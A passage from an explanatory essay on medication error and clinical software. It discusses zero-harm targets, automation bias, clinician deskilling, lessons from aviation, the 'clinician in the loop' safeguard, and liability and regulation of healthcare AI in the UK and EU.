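90 × 0.2 = 18 reports

Reported injuries have fallen by 55%, but actual injuries have fallen by only 10%. Losing reports would be especially harmful for new kinds of error, because hospitals may have no other way to discover them.

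Gandhi agrees that hiding harm is dangerous. She argues that hospitals can reach zero only if they acknowledge harm openly and learn from errors without punishing people. She also points to US organisations through which hospitals can share safety data under federal legal protection. Thomas accepts that a well-funded hospital with supportive leaders at every level might avoid the bad effects of a zero target, but he thinks such hospitals are rare.

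They also differ over government policy. In 2024, the agency that runs Medicare proposed asking hospitals, as part of a safety measure, to commit publicly to zero preventable harm. Gandhi had served on the panel that advised the agency on the measure. Thomas liked much of the rest of it but wanted to replace the commitment with a goal of reducing preventable harm every year. Stockwell, Kayes and Thomas (2022), in *Patient safety*, propose goals for learning and resilience instead of zero. Bowie (2021), in *Is the 'never event' concept a useful safety management strategy*, considers a standard from other complex industries, keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

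Neither Gandhi nor Thomas cites a trial in which some hospitals adopted a zero target and others aimed for yearly improvement. Without one, we can't tell whether the target's benefit to motivation outweighs its effect on reporting. The case for zero is strongest for accidents like the spinal injection of vincristine, where a physical barrier exists and a death is hard to hide. A hospital that rewards zero reports may discourage its staff from finding errors that nobody has named yet.

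## What can staff catch, and what should they be asked to do?

Because staff know things that never reach the record, they find some errors that no software has flagged. In the earlier example, no software could pick out the five misplaced heparin orders among 10,000 that looked the same in the record. But a nurse bringing one of those injections may meet a man with a bandaged eye who expects to go home that afternoon and asks what the injection is for.

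People can also question the task they have been given. Dose-checking software compares an order with a limit, while a pharmacist can ask whether the patient needs the drug at all or whether the limit is wrong. Clinicians likewise noticed that the official instructions for some insulins allowed a dangerous practice. Users' complaints also led hospitals to more than half of the malfunctions that Wright and colleagues collected.

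### Errors that got past the software

At Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, pharmacists join the ward rounds once a week and review patients' drugs. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) reports how often an alert prompted these pharmacists to step in and how often they found the problem without one. The hospital's rule-based software, Meona, has 19 modules for different dangers. Before installing it, staff reviewed the modules and decided to leave 12 off.

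| What the study counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts for 160 patients | 1,799 |
| Alerts that pharmacists reviewed (all severe ones and all duplicate-drug ones) | 647 |
| Reviewed alerts with correct content | 535 |
| Reviewed alerts that were correct and also mattered for the patient | 105 |
| Interventions that an alert prompted | 86 |
| Interventions that no alert prompted | 158 |

The pharmacists made about one unprompted intervention for every patient they discussed, nearly twice as many as the alerts led to. Doctors accepted 92% of all the interventions, so they presumably agreed that most of the problems were real.

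The count of 158 shows that a pharmacist who reads the whole drug list finds plenty that a carefully adjusted rule system misses. It is not a count of novel errors, because a module that the hospital had switched off may have covered some of them, and it doesn't include errors that the pharmacists and the software both missed. Comparable counts for nurses are harder to find.

The alerts took up a lot of the pharmacists' attention but were only modestly useful. The pharmacists dismissed 542 of the 647 alerts they reviewed. For example, a warning that two drugs might raise a patient's potassium was correct but irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal.

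### When no warning appears

People may check less carefully when they work with software than when they work alone. Researchers call it automation bias when someone accepts a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, without enough checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) measured this bias in 120 medical students who prescribed drugs in a simulated system. The students had no decision support in some scenarios and correct support in others. In the rest, the software either missed a real error or warned about a safe drug.

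| What the students did | No software | Software correct | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a prescribing error | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Failed to prescribe a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts reduced missed errors from about half to one in twelve. But when the software failed to warn them, the students missed 78% of errors, far more than with no software.

Whether such software helps therefore depends on its sensitivity, s:

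share of errors missed = 0.083 × s + 0.778 × (1 − s)

If the software had a sensitivity of 80%, people would miss about 22% of errors, less than half as many as without it. The miss rates with and without the software are equal when its sensitivity is about 41%, so even a fairly poor system would be worth having.

But a rule-based system catches almost no novel errors. Suppose the hypothetical hospital with 950 errors of known classes and 50 novel ones installs software that catches 80% of the known errors and none of the novel ones. If its staff behaved like the students, missed known errors would fall from 466 to 211, and missed novel errors would rise from about 25 to 39. The hospital would be much safer overall, but its staff would be worse at finding the novel errors, which the software can't catch.

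Experienced pharmacists may do better than students in a simulation. Omoto and colleagues recommend telling staff which checks the system runs, and this might also reduce the effect.

### Wrong advice from AI

Experience gives only limited protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

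| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A product that gave wrong advice 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust within weeks, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem. But if a product is wrong only once in 500 cases, its users have little reason to stay alert, and they may do worse on that one case than the radiologists did in the experiment.

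Other kinds of clinicians react similarly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy to well below their unaided level. The review reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That is possible only if at most one in ten decisions were accurate to begin with, so the figure is probably an odds ratio.

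The review also reports that people defer to software more when its answer is hard to verify. This makes new kinds of error harder to catch, since clinicians have no standard way to check for a mistake they haven't seen before. Showing the software's reasons doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust wrong advice more.

Rare diseases are a fair test of advice on unfamiliar cases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a language model's list of possible diagnoses significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, but not those of specialists. When the model's answers were biased, most of the benefit disappeared, and further analysis by the model did not restore it. The physicians who gained most from the list were probably also the least able to tell when it was wrong.

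### Do clinicians lose skill?

Automation bias affects people while they use a tool, but using it may also make them worse at the job without it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at several centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The study looked only at examinations done without the AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% after they had become used to it.

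A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, because missed adenomas lead to later cancers. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. For instance, the patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas.

A prospective Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

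| Endoscopists | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall Budzyń and colleagues reported. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Most of the 13 endoscopists had also used the AI for only about 100 examinations, and a skill built over thousands may take longer to fade.

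Both studies concern finding growths on a screen. Neither tells us whether pharmacists who rely on software become worse at noticing a strange order.

### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and other automated systems, gives the classic reason to expect trouble. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

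People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. They are also likely to take over when conditions are unusual, since that is when a machine tends to fail, and unusual conditions demand more skill than normal ones. Operators get that skill from routine work, which the machine now does. Bainbridge noticed that this problem could stay hidden in the first automated plants because their operators had learned the job by hand, but later operators would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems, where people rarely have to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

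The same could happen in a hospital pharmacy if pharmacists stopped reading ordinary orders and saw only the ones that software flags. A wrong heparin order would still look odd to the older pharmacists, because they have read thousands of routine ones and know who normally gets the drug. New pharmacists would mostly see heparin orders that the software had already flagged. They might become very good at judging alerts without learning to notice a wrong order that raised none.

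The argument implies that a hospital can't count on its current staff still being able to find new errors in ten years unless it does something to preserve that ability. Automation may still be the right choice, because if software prevents 255 known errors, as in the example above, it would take a large loss of skill to cancel out the gain.

### What pilots do about it

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by eye doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, describes what airlines learned and what hospitals could copy. One example is the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed and did not realise they had set it up wrongly. Nobody was watching the speed, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in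 the air.

Airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good and the workload is low. Pilots also record figures such as altitude and fuel at regular intervals and compare them with the plan, which keeps them involved even when the automation is working. They must also practise emergencies in simulators, for 48 hours every three years under European rules. A pilot who no longer understands what the automation is doing must reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until the situation is clear.

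For hospitals, Ong and colleagues suggest the following:

- Clinicians would do a minimum number of cases without AI, and the hospital would measure how well they did.
- Training simulations would include cases in which the AI fails.
- Hospitals would sometimes switch the AI off without notice to see whether staff could work safely without it.
- Trainees might not get AI tools until they had learned the basic skills.

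These proposals rest on experience in aviation, not on trials in hospitals, and the two settings differ in relevant ways. Patients vary much more than aircraft of the same model. An automatic landing system also has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it beyond them. Nobody can write an equivalent limit for a language model that checks prescriptions, so a pharmacist can't know in advance which orders are outside its range.

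### Should a clinician be the final guarantee?

Many regulators say a clinician must approve what the software proposes. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), a BMJ article, reports that the Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this safeguard. It is appealing because a clinician knows the patient, can refuse bad advice and is accountable for the decision. It is also popular. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* lists keeping human oversight among the main findings of a UK consultation with 761 respondents.

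Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that relying on clinicians to catch AI errors requires a kind of watchfulness that people can't sustain. They suggest designing AI tools to help clinicians stay vigilant.

Toro-Tobon argues that the safeguard also moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time. In his example, a specialist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool then flags as probable cancer. Agreeing with the tool could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Disagreeing means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient, and risking a legal claim if the tool turns out to be right, so even a specialist who is confident in the diagnosis has good reasons to give in.

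Rattan (2025) points out in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* that clinicians get tired, rush and misjudge. He writes that as AI improves, a person who was supposed to correct the machine may start to introduce errors where the system would have been right. He stresses that this is a possible future, and that today's AI still needs clinicians because it is fragile and doesn't fully understand patients' values and circumstances.

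A small calculation shows how this reversal could happen. Suppose software is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases. Clinicians who review its answers correct 30% of the wrong ones and spoil 1% of the right ones:

errors corrected: 500 × 0.3 = 150

errors introduced: 9,500 × 0.01 = 95

The review prevents 55 errors overall. If a better version of the system is wrong in only 1% of cases and the clinicians behave as before, they correct 30 errors and introduce 99, so the review adds 69 errors overall.

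There is some evidence that clinicians add little to a model's answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In the NOHARM project, physicians using AI also scored lower than the leading models did alone.

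These tests, however, leave out most of what staff can contribute. A written case contains everything the test-taker needs and offers no patient to talk to, so the test cannot measure whether staff would notice missing information or a record that describes the wrong person. The averages in the calculation can also hide what staff contribute. Software that is wrong in 1% of all cases may be wrong every time a particular new mistake occurs, and a nurse who catches that mistake is useful even if her opinion on the other 99% would add nothing.

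Both sides may be right, but about different tasks. Asking clinicians to second-guess the software on everything it can read is likely to become a waste of their time and eventually harmful, but asking them about things it can't read should stay useful for much longer.

### Five jobs for staff

Hospitals have several ways to divide the work between people and software, and they can combine them.

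| Job | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review every output | Spotting advice that conflicts with what the reviewer knows about the patient | Very little time for each case |
| Review selected cases | Giving difficult cases proper attention | Misses errors that look ordinary |
| Decide first, then see the advice | Protecting the clinician's own judgement | Takes longer |
| Investigate anomalies | Finding faults that affect many patients | Usually starts after the first patients are affected |
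| Practise without the tool | Keeping the skills that the other jobs need | Some patients lose the tool's help |

Pharmacists in a large health system can't properly review every order. The American system with 21.4 million orders a year handles about 58,600 a day. Spending ten seconds on each would take 163 hours a day, or 20 pharmacists working eight-hour shifts without a break. In ten seconds, a pharmacist can approve an order but can rarely find out why the patient is getting it.

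Reviewing only selected cases gives staff time to think, and CHILD's questions to physicians are one example of this approach. Its success depends on how the cases are selected. If the hospital selects them by the software's own risk score, staff will never see errors in cases the software scores as low-risk. Adding a random 1% sample would do little to protect patients, because it would include only about one in every 100 novel errors.

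Deciding before seeing the advice could protect against automation bias. In the prescribing experiment, people without software missed 49.1% of errors. Suppose a pharmacist checks each order that carefully, then sees the result from software that has a sensitivity of 80%, and ignores 8.3% of its correct alerts. The share of errors missed would be:

0.491 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.083) ≈ 13%

That compares with 22% when the alerts are there from the start. For errors that the software can't detect, the pharmacist would miss 49% instead of 78%.

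The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the errors people overlook are no harder for software to catch than other errors, and that pharmacists who know a second check is coming will work as hard as if there were none. The method also takes more time, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the first dose of a cancer drug. It would only partly help the thyroid specialist, who had formed an opinion before the AI disagreed but faced the same pressure to give in.

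Investigating anomalies makes the most use of people's ability to question the task. It includes finding out why an alert has stopped firing, asking nurses why they draw insulin from a pen, and reading the incident reports that fit no category. One discovery can protect every later patient, while correcting a single order protects only one. Reading and dismissing 542 alerts left the Erlangen pharmacists less time for this work.

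Practising without the tool finds few errors by itself, and it can harm patients, whereas pilots can fly by hand in good weather without harming passengers. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced endoscopists found growths in about eight more patients out of every 100 when they had the AI, so practising without it could mean missing growths in about eight patients per 100 examinations. One solution is to let the clinician finish the examination and then show what the AI detected before the patient leaves. For prescriptions, staff can practise on old or invented orders.

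Measuring each person's skill is hard because it takes many examinations. Researchers need about 820 examinations before a change and 820 after it to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%. An endoscopist who did 100 unaided examinations a year would need about eight years to do the second 820. Hospitals could instead pool results across a department, or give everyone the same test cases with known answers. The UK's diabetic eye screening programme already regularly tests the staff who grade its images.

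A hospital with few pharmacists can't do all of this. I expect it to find the most novel errors by fully reviewing the sickest patients' drugs, as at Erlangen, and by setting aside time to investigate anomalies. Signing every output is the easiest of the five jobs to write into a policy, but probably the least useful for finding novel errors.

### Who is responsible when both miss the error?

Staff may be legally responsible for an error even if they had no realistic chance of catching it. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes a paper in which Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, describes the dilemma. A doctor who rejects a system's correct advice may be accused of negligence, and one who follows its wrong advice may become the "liability sink", the easiest person to sue. A patient would find it harder to sue the developer, because courts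 in England and Wales have held that software alone is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The law isn't fully settled, and the Law Commission plans to review it.

Mark DasGupta of the Pharmacists' Defence Association warned in October 2026 that pharmacists too could become liability sinks while AI regulation is at an early stage (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*). Their regulator, the GPhC, expects them to meet its professional standards at all times, including when they use AI, but has no role in assessing whether the tools are safe (GPhC, 2026). The medicines regulator, the MHRA, covers many of these tools as medical devices.

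The UK government has promised to share the burden more widely. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* proposed distinct duties for manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that contracts would state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" after a product goes into use. The commission also wants manufacturers to get guidance on how people actually work with their products. HSSIB, which investigates health care safety in England, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

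The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). This didn't immediately change any laws, as Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) points out, so the legal position of a pharmacist who approves a wrong order is unchanged for now.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes helping those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It may be unclear which hospital software these duties cover. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that MedTech Europe, an industry group, sees legal uncertainty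 for devices that combine rules with AI, as several of the prescription checkers described earlier do.

Utah has moved in the opposite direction by allowing automated prescription renewals. Renewals are a reasonable place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. But if the original prescription was a mistake, automatic renewal repeats it and removes a chance for someone to ask the patient what the drug is for.
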